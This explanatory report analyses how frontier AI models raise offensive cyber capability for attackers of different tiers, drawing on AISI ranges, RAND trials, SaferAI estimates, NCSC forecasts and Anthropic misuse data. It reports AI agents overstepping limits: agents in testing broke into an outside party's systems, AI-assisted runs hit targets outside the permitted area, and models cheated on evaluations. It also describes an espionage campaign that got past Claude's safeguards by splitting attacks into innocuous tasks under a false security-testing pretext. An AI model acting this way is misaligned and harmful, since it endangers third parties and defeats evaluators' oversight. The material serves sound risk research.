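AISI also measures tasks by the time an expert would need. According to its May 2026 publication *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the figure for leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or increased almost sixfold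 each year.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by so much that AISI could no longer measure them well. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI had set a fairly low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task for both models to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time at all.

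### The two cyber ranges

Real attacks require many steps in sequence, so AISI built two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control of it. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

| Model | When reported | Average steps on The Last Ones | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
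| GPT-4o | Early 2026 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 9.8 (10 million tokens) | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight release planned) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
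| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens unless the table gives a different limit. The July figures for Kimi K3 and the US models come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the whole attack. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

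Progress on Cooling Tower came later but was just as abrupt. In the tests AISI reported early in 2026, the best models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps. In April, Mythos Preview still couldn't finish, though it got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems, not the industrial ones. By May, a newer version of the model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. The ranking of models with similar results is therefore uncertain, but the rise from 1.7 steps to 28.5 is too large to be chance.

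The average number of steps completed can also overstate progress, because the later steps take longer. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best attempt completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%. Those steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. The first 22 steps average about 16 minutes each, and the last ten about 48 minutes. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

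Each attempt costs little. At advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the cheapest but got less far than the others.

Even an OC1 operation, limited to $1,000, could pay for 11 runs at $85 each. If a model succeeded in one run out of ten, as Kimi K3 did, an attacker with 11 independent runs would have about a 69% chance of at least one success. The chance would probably be lower against a real company, since an early failure might alert the defenders.

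Whether using an AI model is cheaper than hiring people depends on the attacker. A model that costs $85 per run and succeeds one time in ten costs an average of $850 per success. If a person would need twenty hours for the same task, the work would cost about $5,000 at the salary Google DeepMind assumed for its security specialists. It would cost $220 at the Conti ransomware group's average wage, though Conti might not find an expert for that little.

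### Why an expert-level score does not make an expert attacker

"Expert" on AISI's ladder describes the difficulty of a task. Besides solving such tasks, a person with ten years' experience can usually choose a target, notice when a defender has become suspicious and abandon a plan that isn't working. AISI says that even its expert-level challenges test particular skills in isolation.

The ranges combine those skills but leave out much of what makes an attack difficult. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have built in a route to the goal, which a real network may not have. Nobody is defending the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but that the result doesn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

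The 20-hour range also involves little work compared with the operations in RAND's upper levels. If an OC2 operation lasts three 40-hour weeks, the range is a sixth of its labour. An OC3 operation with ten professionals working for six months takes about 10,000 hours, and the range is 0.2% of that. A model that completes the range has done a few days' work for one expert, which is well within OC2, but has not shown that it can do the work of a criminal syndicate.

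Scores can also overstate a model's skill if the model recalls published solutions or cheats. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

There are equally good reasons to think some scores are too low. AISI uses a simple harness for its short tasks and expects recent models would get further on the ranges if given more than 100 million tokens. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. A model can also do things that no individual expert can, such as working on hundreds of targets at once. Its abilities don't match those of a person at any tier, because it fails at some tasks that people can do quickly but easily completes others that they find hard.

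An expert-level score is therefore good evidence that an attacker no longer needs a human expert for that kind of task. To find out which attackers benefit, a tester still has to establish which ones lacked such an expert and what else they lack.

### What testers do when the tests become too easy

Hard tests are most useful to a developer when the model fails them. If a model can't exploit a known vulnerability even with good tools and a large budget, it is unlikely to help much with harder attacks, and the developer can rule out that it has reached the higher thresholds. Once models pass nearly every task, the test can't rule anything out, nor can it show which of two models is stronger or the limits of either one's abilities.

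In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. The conditions for Critical are the same as those for OpenAI's Tier 3.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company settled the question. OpenAI first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, whereas in the tests of Kimi K3 that July, the most capable models had run their own code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

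The company worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days outside the test and used them in an exploit.

Security experts then led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in both. It built one attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

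These last tests are much closer to the threshold than a puzzle with a hidden flag, because the software is real and nobody knew about the vulnerabilities beforehand. But they are harder to repeat and compare, because another laboratory might choose different software or experts, and the vendor will patch the flaws once it learns of them. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so a developer that has tested only a few products must still judge how far the result extends to others.

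AISI plans to make its ranges harder by adding active monitoring, real-time responses to attacks, and software that detects attacks on individual machines. These defenses would let testers measure whether a model can succeed without being noticed, which the current ranges don't test. Avoiding detection matters most for groups that spy. AISI also plans to study how well models find vulnerabilities in real systems.

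More realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. OpenAI reports that agents taking a test called ExploitGym broke into an outside party's systems, in what it calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. Anyone testing whether a model can carry out a high-tier attack now has to contain the model in case it can.

Testers can also learn more from tasks that every model solves if they record the cost, time and number of attempts. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Their pass rates are the same, but an attacker with $1,000 could complete 80 such tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and about 3,570 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

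## Which tiers gain most from AI?

The evidence on which attackers gain most from AI comes from experiments with people, experts' estimates and official forecasts. Experiments are the most reliable, but they cover only the lower tiers, so the evidence on the upper tiers comes mainly from estimates and forecasts.

### RAND's trial with novices and technical users

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only half had AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

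To study attackers below the level of expert hackers, RAND compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. These groups correspond roughly to the people who might carry out OC1 and OC2 operations. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that led participants through a whole attack.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
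|---|---|---|
| Increase in the share who completed the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |

Most of the estimates of uplift were not statistically significant, so the gap between novices and technical participants may be due to chance. As a rough calculation, suppose half of the participants were novices, with about 39 in each arm of the trial, and around half of them completed the chain. The margin of error on the novices' gain would then be about 22 percentage points either way, more than the 18 points that RAND observed. The margin on the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would be about 31 points. RAND would have needed roughly 1,850 volunteers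 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points.

The difficulty of the chains also affects which group seems to gain more. If 80% of technical participants could finish the easiest chain unaided, AI could add at most 20 percentage points to their completion rate. The harder chains couldn't show who benefited more because nearly everyone failed them. To compare tiers, a tester therefore needs tasks that some people in each tier can complete and others can't.

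Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Such help can raise the completion rate even if the AI adds nothing in later stages. Suppose 40% of novices get through the first stage and half of those finish, so 20% complete the chain. If AI raises the first figure to 70% and the second stays the same, 35% complete it. A tester who recorded only completions might wrongly conclude that the model was good at the later stages.

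Some of this uplift may not carry over to real attackers. A volunteer who gets stuck may lose interest, while an extortionist who expects to be paid has a stronger reason to keep trying even without AI. But a bored teenager might behave much like the volunteers. RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because they have AI.

The speed figures cover only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the figures would understate how much time AI saves a given person.

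Refusals also reduced the benefit of AI. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could do with ordinary, safeguarded models. An attacker with an open-weight model, or a reliable way around the safeguards, would have lost less time to refusals.

### The same challenges with AI agents

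Newer models soon surpassed the trial's results. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test in which Claude Code, a program that lets a Claude model run commands on a computer, attempted the same challenges using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The human participants had eight hours and chatbots from 2025. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20.

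The researchers used simple prompts that required no real hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process stopped responding. They concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now complete the challenges.

If an agent always succeeds, the uplift for any group is 100% minus the share who would have succeeded without it. On the harder chains, where hardly any novices or technical users had succeeded unaided, both groups would gain nearly 100 percentage points. On the easiest chain, the group with the lower unaided success rate would gain more. Novices may therefore gain more than technical users only on easy attacks.

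However, RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves, so this was not a second trial, and the result doesn't show how many novices would give up while installing the software or fail to notice that it had stopped. The targets also had no active defenders.

The researchers saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system. A low-tier attacker might benefit in the same way from a system that a more skilled intruder had broken into and the owner had only partly repaired. Testers therefore need to reset a machine fully between runs, or the second model's score will include some of the first model's work.

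### Experienced hackers gain too

A later experiment suggests that AI can help people who already have some skill more than RAND's 5-point gain for technical participants might imply. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people break into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They matched 40 participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience of this work, and randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash while the other worked without AI.

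Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network. Only its outer section was reachable from outside. Participants earned from 1 point for a minor piece of security information to 8 points for complete control of a machine or its main function. Yu and colleagues also ran the AI once on its own.

| | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 (one run) |
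| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | Not applicable |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | Not applicable |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked or scanned targets outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be chance. But the advantage shrank towards the top. The median score was more than four times as high with AI and the mean about two and a half times as high, while the best score came from someone without AI. This pattern fits the idea that AI brings weaker hackers closer to stronger ones, though one outstanding result isn't enough to show that experts gain nothing.

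All 40 participants gained a foothold in the outer section, but most of those without AI got no further. Only three of them reached the internal network, compared with 13 people with AI. Once inside, the three found weaknesses in an average of 8.0 machines or other assets, and the 13 in an average of 7.8. AI made people much more likely to reach the internal network but made little difference to how far they went afterwards, although three people are too few to establish this firmly.

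The AI alone scored higher than the average person with AI but never reached the internal network. If Yu and colleagues had measured only points, they might have concluded that the human added nothing.

People with AI also acted outside the permitted area far more often than those without it (505 times versus 8), though four of them accounted for 87% of these actions. Criminals have no permitted area to respect, but such indiscriminate activity might expose a spy who wants to remain unnoticed, so the same assistance could be less useful to an intelligence service than to an extortionist.

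Hacking contests are weaker evidence, and two accounts of one contest conflict. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, in a three-day contest with 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of the others. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI helped lower-ranked teams most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) instead reports productivity gains for experienced teams and worse outcomes for less-skilled ones.

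Neither reading settles the question, because the organisers did not assign AI to teams at random. A team that can connect an AI agent to a contest may already be better than average. A low final rank is also a poor measure of skill, since a good team may have entered late or stopped after a few challenges.

### SaferAI's formula for damage

Estimates can cover attackers who would never join an experiment. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report, researchers led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, estimated how AI changes the damage from nine kinds of attack. They linked each one to an OC level and multiplied four factors:

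expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The report's worked example is ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by OC3 groups. Without AI, it assumes ten groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

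Because the factors multiply, small improvements compound. If AI raised each of the four by 20%, the damage would slightly more than double.

The formula measures harm to victims, which can differ from the attackers' gain. About $650,000 of the damage per attack is the victim's recovery cost. The ransom adds only $165,000 on average, because SaferAI assumes that 30% of victims pay a ransom of $550,000. If AI halved a group's costs and the group kept the savings, the group would gain, but the estimated damage would stay the same. The damage would rise only if the group attacked more often, succeeded more often or did more harm per attack.

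SaferAI estimates an attack's chance of success by splitting the attack into ATT&CK tactics and multiplying the chances of passing each one. For the OC3 ransomware groups, it gives 65% for moving inside the network, 90% for collecting data, 90% for controlling the malware remotely and 80% for the final encryption, which together come to about 42%. The overall estimate is 6.4%, so the remaining steps must have a combined chance of about 15%. They include getting in, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights, so a model that helped only with the later steps would leave most of the difficulty in place.

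### Human experts and simulated experts

No existing data show how much an attacker's chance of success rises when a model's test score goes up. SaferAI therefore asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. It used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Nine of the 43 experts it approached agreed to take part.

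The tasks came from two public tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid outside researchers a reward. SaferAI assumed that no safeguards limited attackers' access to a model's abilities.

A single scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, so the nine experts covered only the OC3 attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by instructing copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five kinds of specialist. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

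SaferAI compared the human and simulated experts on the scenario that both covered. The simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average for probabilities, but up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The comparison across tiers therefore depends mostly on estimates from a language model that seems to underestimate uplift.

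### What the nine scenarios show about tiers

These are SaferAI's results for the best models of late 2025:

| Level | Attack | Estimated change in annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing, then altering invoices to redirect payments | Largest increase |
| OC2 | Stealing data with purchased passwords | Increase, with many more attacks but no better chance of success |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords through phishing and selling them | Increase |
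| OC3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Increase |
| OC3 | Ransomware against smaller companies | Increase |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large companies | Decrease |
| OC4 | Sabotage of smaller infrastructure, such as a regional electricity supplier | Increase |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure | Increase |
| OC5 | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Decrease |

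The simulated experts expected AI to help OC1 attackers write personalised emails and gather information about their victims. That is plausible, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests persuasive writing, so the study's largest increase is for an ability that its tests didn't measure. The increase is also relative to the scenario's own starting point, and a doubling from $10 million adds less damage than a 10% rise from $1 billion.

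SaferAI found no steady pattern in gains from AI between OC1 and OC5. Tier may still matter, because the type of attack and the target changed along with the attacker. The only OC1 scenario is phishing and the only OC5 scenario is espionage, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between them is due to the attacker. A fairer comparison would vary only the attacker. SaferAI also chose scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference and left out unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, so its nine scenarios are not a representative sample of what each tier can do.

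The human experts' discussion suggests that groups within a tier differ widely. Some experts thought that AI would help the weaker OC3 groups more than the stronger ones, which already had the skills. Others replied that weaker groups carry out fewer attacks. As a comparison, they noted that the top eight sellers of access to hacked networks account for 80% of all listings. If the strongest groups carried out 80 of every 100 successful attacks, a model that doubled the weaker groups' successes would raise the total by only 20%. A 25% increase in the strongest groups' successes would have the same effect.

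They also disagreed about whether AI would create new OC3 groups. The hardest part of joining a ransomware operation may not be technical. LockBit, a large operation, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously from a well-known group. AI can't easily supply the deposit or the reputation.

### Why espionage appeared to lose from AI

The estimated fall for OC5 espionage would be surprising if it were real, because an intelligence service that found an AI tool unhelpful could stop using it. The simulated experts said AI tools might mislead operators and slow them down, but thought a group this capable could limit the problem.

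The fall may instead come from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution whose mean depends on the lowest plausible value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest plausible value *b*:

mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

Suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 10 attacks a year but could be anywhere from 1 to 200. The mean is about 40 because the small chance of a very high number pulls it up. Now suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 12 but gives a range of only 5 to 25. The mean falls to 13, so the model records a drop of about two-thirds even though the expert predicted more attacks.

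SaferAI found that its simulated experts often gave ranges much narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones. In the OC5 scenario, all four factors fell. If each fell by only 10%, total damage would fall by 34%. The same problem affected the estimate for ransomware against large companies, the other scenario in which damage appeared to fall, so neither result is good evidence that these attackers gain nothing from AI.

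### What has changed since the estimates

SaferAI also estimated the damage if AI reached saturation, meaning it could reliably solve every task in both Cybench and BountyBench. The best scores it used at the time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), head of the Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional subcommittee in June that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench task. That meets the condition for Cybench but does not show that it has been met for BountyBench.

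The difference matters because SaferAI linked each factor to only one of the tests. The table shows the simulated experts' most likely values for some factors in the scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller companies.

| Factor | Linked test | Late-2025 AI | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting in | BountyBench | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | BountyBench | 76% | 82% |
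| Number of groups | BountyBench | 12 | 18 |
| Chance of moving inside the network | Cybench | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of completing the encryption | Cybench | 82% | 84% |
| Victim's recovery cost | Cybench | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Completing Cybench alone therefore changes little. Most of the increase depends on BountyBench, which requires a model to find real flaws. GPT-6 Astra's discovery of unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and operating system suggests that the best current models can do this kind of work, although it is not a BountyBench score.

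If both conditions hold, SaferAI's models imply more damage than in late 2025. The chance of success rises in every scenario except OC5 espionage, where it stays about the same. The reasoning changes most clearly for OC4 attacks on large infrastructure, where the simulated experts wrote that late-2025 AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve all the tasks probably could. On this view, attackers in the upper tiers gain little until models can write advanced exploits, and then gain quickly.

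The risk models cannot represent further progress once a test is saturated. The research group Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview seemed similar on tests that both had nearly solved, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. SaferAI's formula would estimate about the same damage for both. These estimates could hide a difference that matters most to attackers whose bottleneck is exploit development.

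SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions. It also held defences constant, so the estimates leave out any improvement defenders make with AI.

### The NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC has an advantage over academic researchers in judging the top tiers because its analysts can use classified intelligence, but readers can't check that evidence. The NCSC's January 2024 assessment covered the following two years and assumed no major breakthrough in AI. It used four grades, in ascending order: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

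| Activity | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies that sell to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
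| Moving inside the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Carrying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC expected the least-skilled group to gain most in reconnaissance and social engineering, but to gain nothing in moving around a network. These attackers would break into more accounts but still couldn't do much with them. That can still help more capable attackers, such as ransomware groups, which can buy the stolen logins to get into their victims' networks.

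The middle group, which includes organised criminals, had the lowest rating for malware and exploits. The analysts thought that AI could produce malware able to evade security filters only if it learned from good examples, and that some leading states might have large enough collections of them. Novices had so little ability that even modest help would be an improvement. Organised criminals could already write malware, so they started from a higher base. The analysts thought that established criminal groups probably had enough data and resources to gain something from AI, but did not suggest that their malware collections matched a leading state's.

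In May 2025 the NCSC published a second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The agency expected the most important development to be AI that helps find and exploit vulnerabilities. Skilled attackers were highly likely to get better at finding zero-days, but only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Novices would gain, again from a low base, in opportunistic information gathering and disruption. The agency judged fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027 and expected that skilled people would still need to take part.

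### How well the forecasts have held up

The 2024 forecast for novices was reasonable for the period it covered. RAND's trial ended in January 2026, two years after the forecast, and its novices gained mainly at the start of an attack and still couldn't complete the harder chains. By April, the forecast was outdated because Claude Code could complete those chains for a user with no hacking skills.

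Later evidence fits the low ratings for moving inside a network less well. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, AI made experienced people more than four times as likely to reach the internal network. Meserole also reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents for this phase and other phases.

The analysts also expected advanced uses to depend on AI expertise and access to good data, which favoured leading states. That assumption proved too restrictive. General-purpose commercial models can now find zero-days, so an attacker doesn't need a private collection of malware or a team to train a model. Access to the strongest models has become a more important barrier. When Sperisen and colleagues published their results, Anthropic still restricted who could use Mythos Preview, but the publicly available models were already enough for RAND's challenges.

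The forecast about fully automated attacks is harder to judge. In British government assessments, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25–35%, so such an attack before 2027 would not by itself prove the analysts wrong. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos was the first model to clear all of AISI's attack simulations, but the forecast concerned advanced attacks in the real world, where defenders respond. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 was closer to what the forecast described, because an AI agent coordinated the operation, but people still directed it.

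Experts disagree about whether this progress was predictable. Meserole argues that it followed a long-standing trend, citing a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%. AISI, which tests models directly on hacking tasks, found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its earlier trends.

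A forecast about a tier can become outdated within months. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every 8 months, and three months later it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. Over two years, the tasks would become 8 times as long at the slower rate and about 34 times as long at the faster one. A forecaster using the slower rate could expect an attack to remain beyond novices for years when novices were only months away from being able to carry it out.

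## Do the tiers still work when AI does most of the attack?

Ranking attackers with a single number works well only if skill, staff and money rise together. They used to, more or less, because skilled hackers are scarce and expensive. AI models weaken this link because an attacker can now buy a lot of skilled work by the token, without a team or much training.

Records of real misuse give some idea of how far the link has weakened. Most of the detailed records come from Anthropic, which can see what people ask of its Claude models but not of other companies' models.

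### What separated high-risk attackers from the rest

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because they had enough detail to match against ATT&CK. It records 13,873 actions. Most of these attackers used AI to prepare attacks or hide their tools, and few used it to move around inside a victim's network.

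| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising code or files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 56% |
| Disabling or avoiding security software | 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of techniques an attacker used correlated only weakly with this score (0.27). It also differed little by skill, with the least skilled attackers using about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

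Technical sophistication was little better as a predictor. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so it accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The phase in which attackers used AI was more informative. The 54 accounts that used it to move inside a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

These results are weaker evidence against skill-based tiers than they seem. Claude graded each attacker's sophistication from their prompts and tool use, and people who leave the work to a model show little of their own skill. The best hackers may also have avoided detection or used other models, which would narrow the range of skill in the sample and lower the correlation.

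The finding about movement inside networks may be partly circular. The risk score includes the harm an attacker did or could do, and an investigator would presumably give a higher rating to someone already inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues removed sophistication from the score before testing its correlation with the rest, but they describe no similar correction for movement inside networks.

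The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Better detection may explain part of this rise, but attackers also changed what they asked AI to do. Using AI to find accounts inside a compromised network became 8.9% more common, while using it for phishing became 8.6% less common. If this continues, asking AI for help inside a compromised network will also stop distinguishing the most dangerous attackers.

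### Anthropic's alternative to tiers

The risk score, called the AI Risk Enablement Score, is the sum of three parts:

risk score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

"Threat" covers the attacker's intent, skill, efforts to avoid detection and links to known groups. "Vulnerability" here means how much the model could contribute to the harm and how easily the attacker could automate use of the model. "Impact" covers actual or potential consequences.

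Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them because they want to notice cases where one part is missing. One of their examples is a beginner who accidentally creates a program that could spread by itself. Suppose this case scores 5 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 15 for impact. Adding the scores gives 50, but multiplying them as fractions of their maximums would give only about 6 out of 100.

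A determined extortionist who got little help from Claude might also score 50, with 30 points for threat, 10 for vulnerability and 10 for impact. An investigator can tell from the total that both accounts deserve attention, but not how they differ, and a tier number would have the same limitation. Guru and colleagues also sort the totals into low, medium, high and critical tiers.

A tester would learn most from the vulnerability part, which comes closest to separating the model's contribution from the attacker's. But investigators calculate the score from what people have already done with a model, so it can't replace testing the model before release. The score also doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so its weak correlation with sophistication doesn't mean that skill no longer matters to success.

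### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

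The operators built software around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, writing code to exploit them, stealing passwords and sorting the data it took. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

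| Step | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and using it to get in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting a database and sorting its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

In these two examples, the operator accounted for about 3–5% of the working time. Anthropic puts the human share of the whole campaign higher, at 10–20%, presumably because people also had to select targets and set up each operation.

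Claude's results were unreliable. They sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery, so the operators had to check them. The campaign used mostly open-source tools. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a think tank analysis, adds that the campaign relied on existing weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that its actual impact is unknown.

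The group used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk attackers in the later study, but received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software that let Claude carry out one stage after another. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so an analyst who counted techniques would have missed what made the campaign unusual.

The campaign is hard to place on RAND's scale. State sponsorship suggests OC4, but Anthropic calls the group "well-resourced" without giving its staff or budget. RAND's scale also ranks single operations, so the effort should be counted per target. For example, if five people spent ten weeks attacking 30 organisations (invented figures), each target would take less than two weeks of one person's time, which is within the limits of OC2.

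The results suggest a higher level. Anthropic judges that such a system can do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers, and a team of ten professionals counts as OC3. But most of the intrusions apparently failed. If "a handful" means five, the success rate was about 17%. Human teams might not accept so many failures, but failures matter less when each attempt takes an operator so little time.

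RAND's definitions help answer this question because they rank an operation by what it can do, whether people or AI agents do the work. By those definitions, the campaign's hacking was probably OC3 and its backing probably OC4, however few people were involved.

### The argument that the tiers are merging

By September 2026 Anthropic had seen similar methods in every class of attacker it investigated. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals, and that the main difference between them is now intent. Four of the paper's cases test this claim. Anthropic did not assign OC levels to them, so the table's last two columns are rough estimates.

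| Attackers | What they did | Level suggested by their resources | Level their hacking resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Targeted 42 organisations, mostly political, and got into at least 14 | OC1 or OC2 | OC3 |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month | OC2 or OC3 | OC4 |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Took over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | OC2 or OC3 | OC3 |
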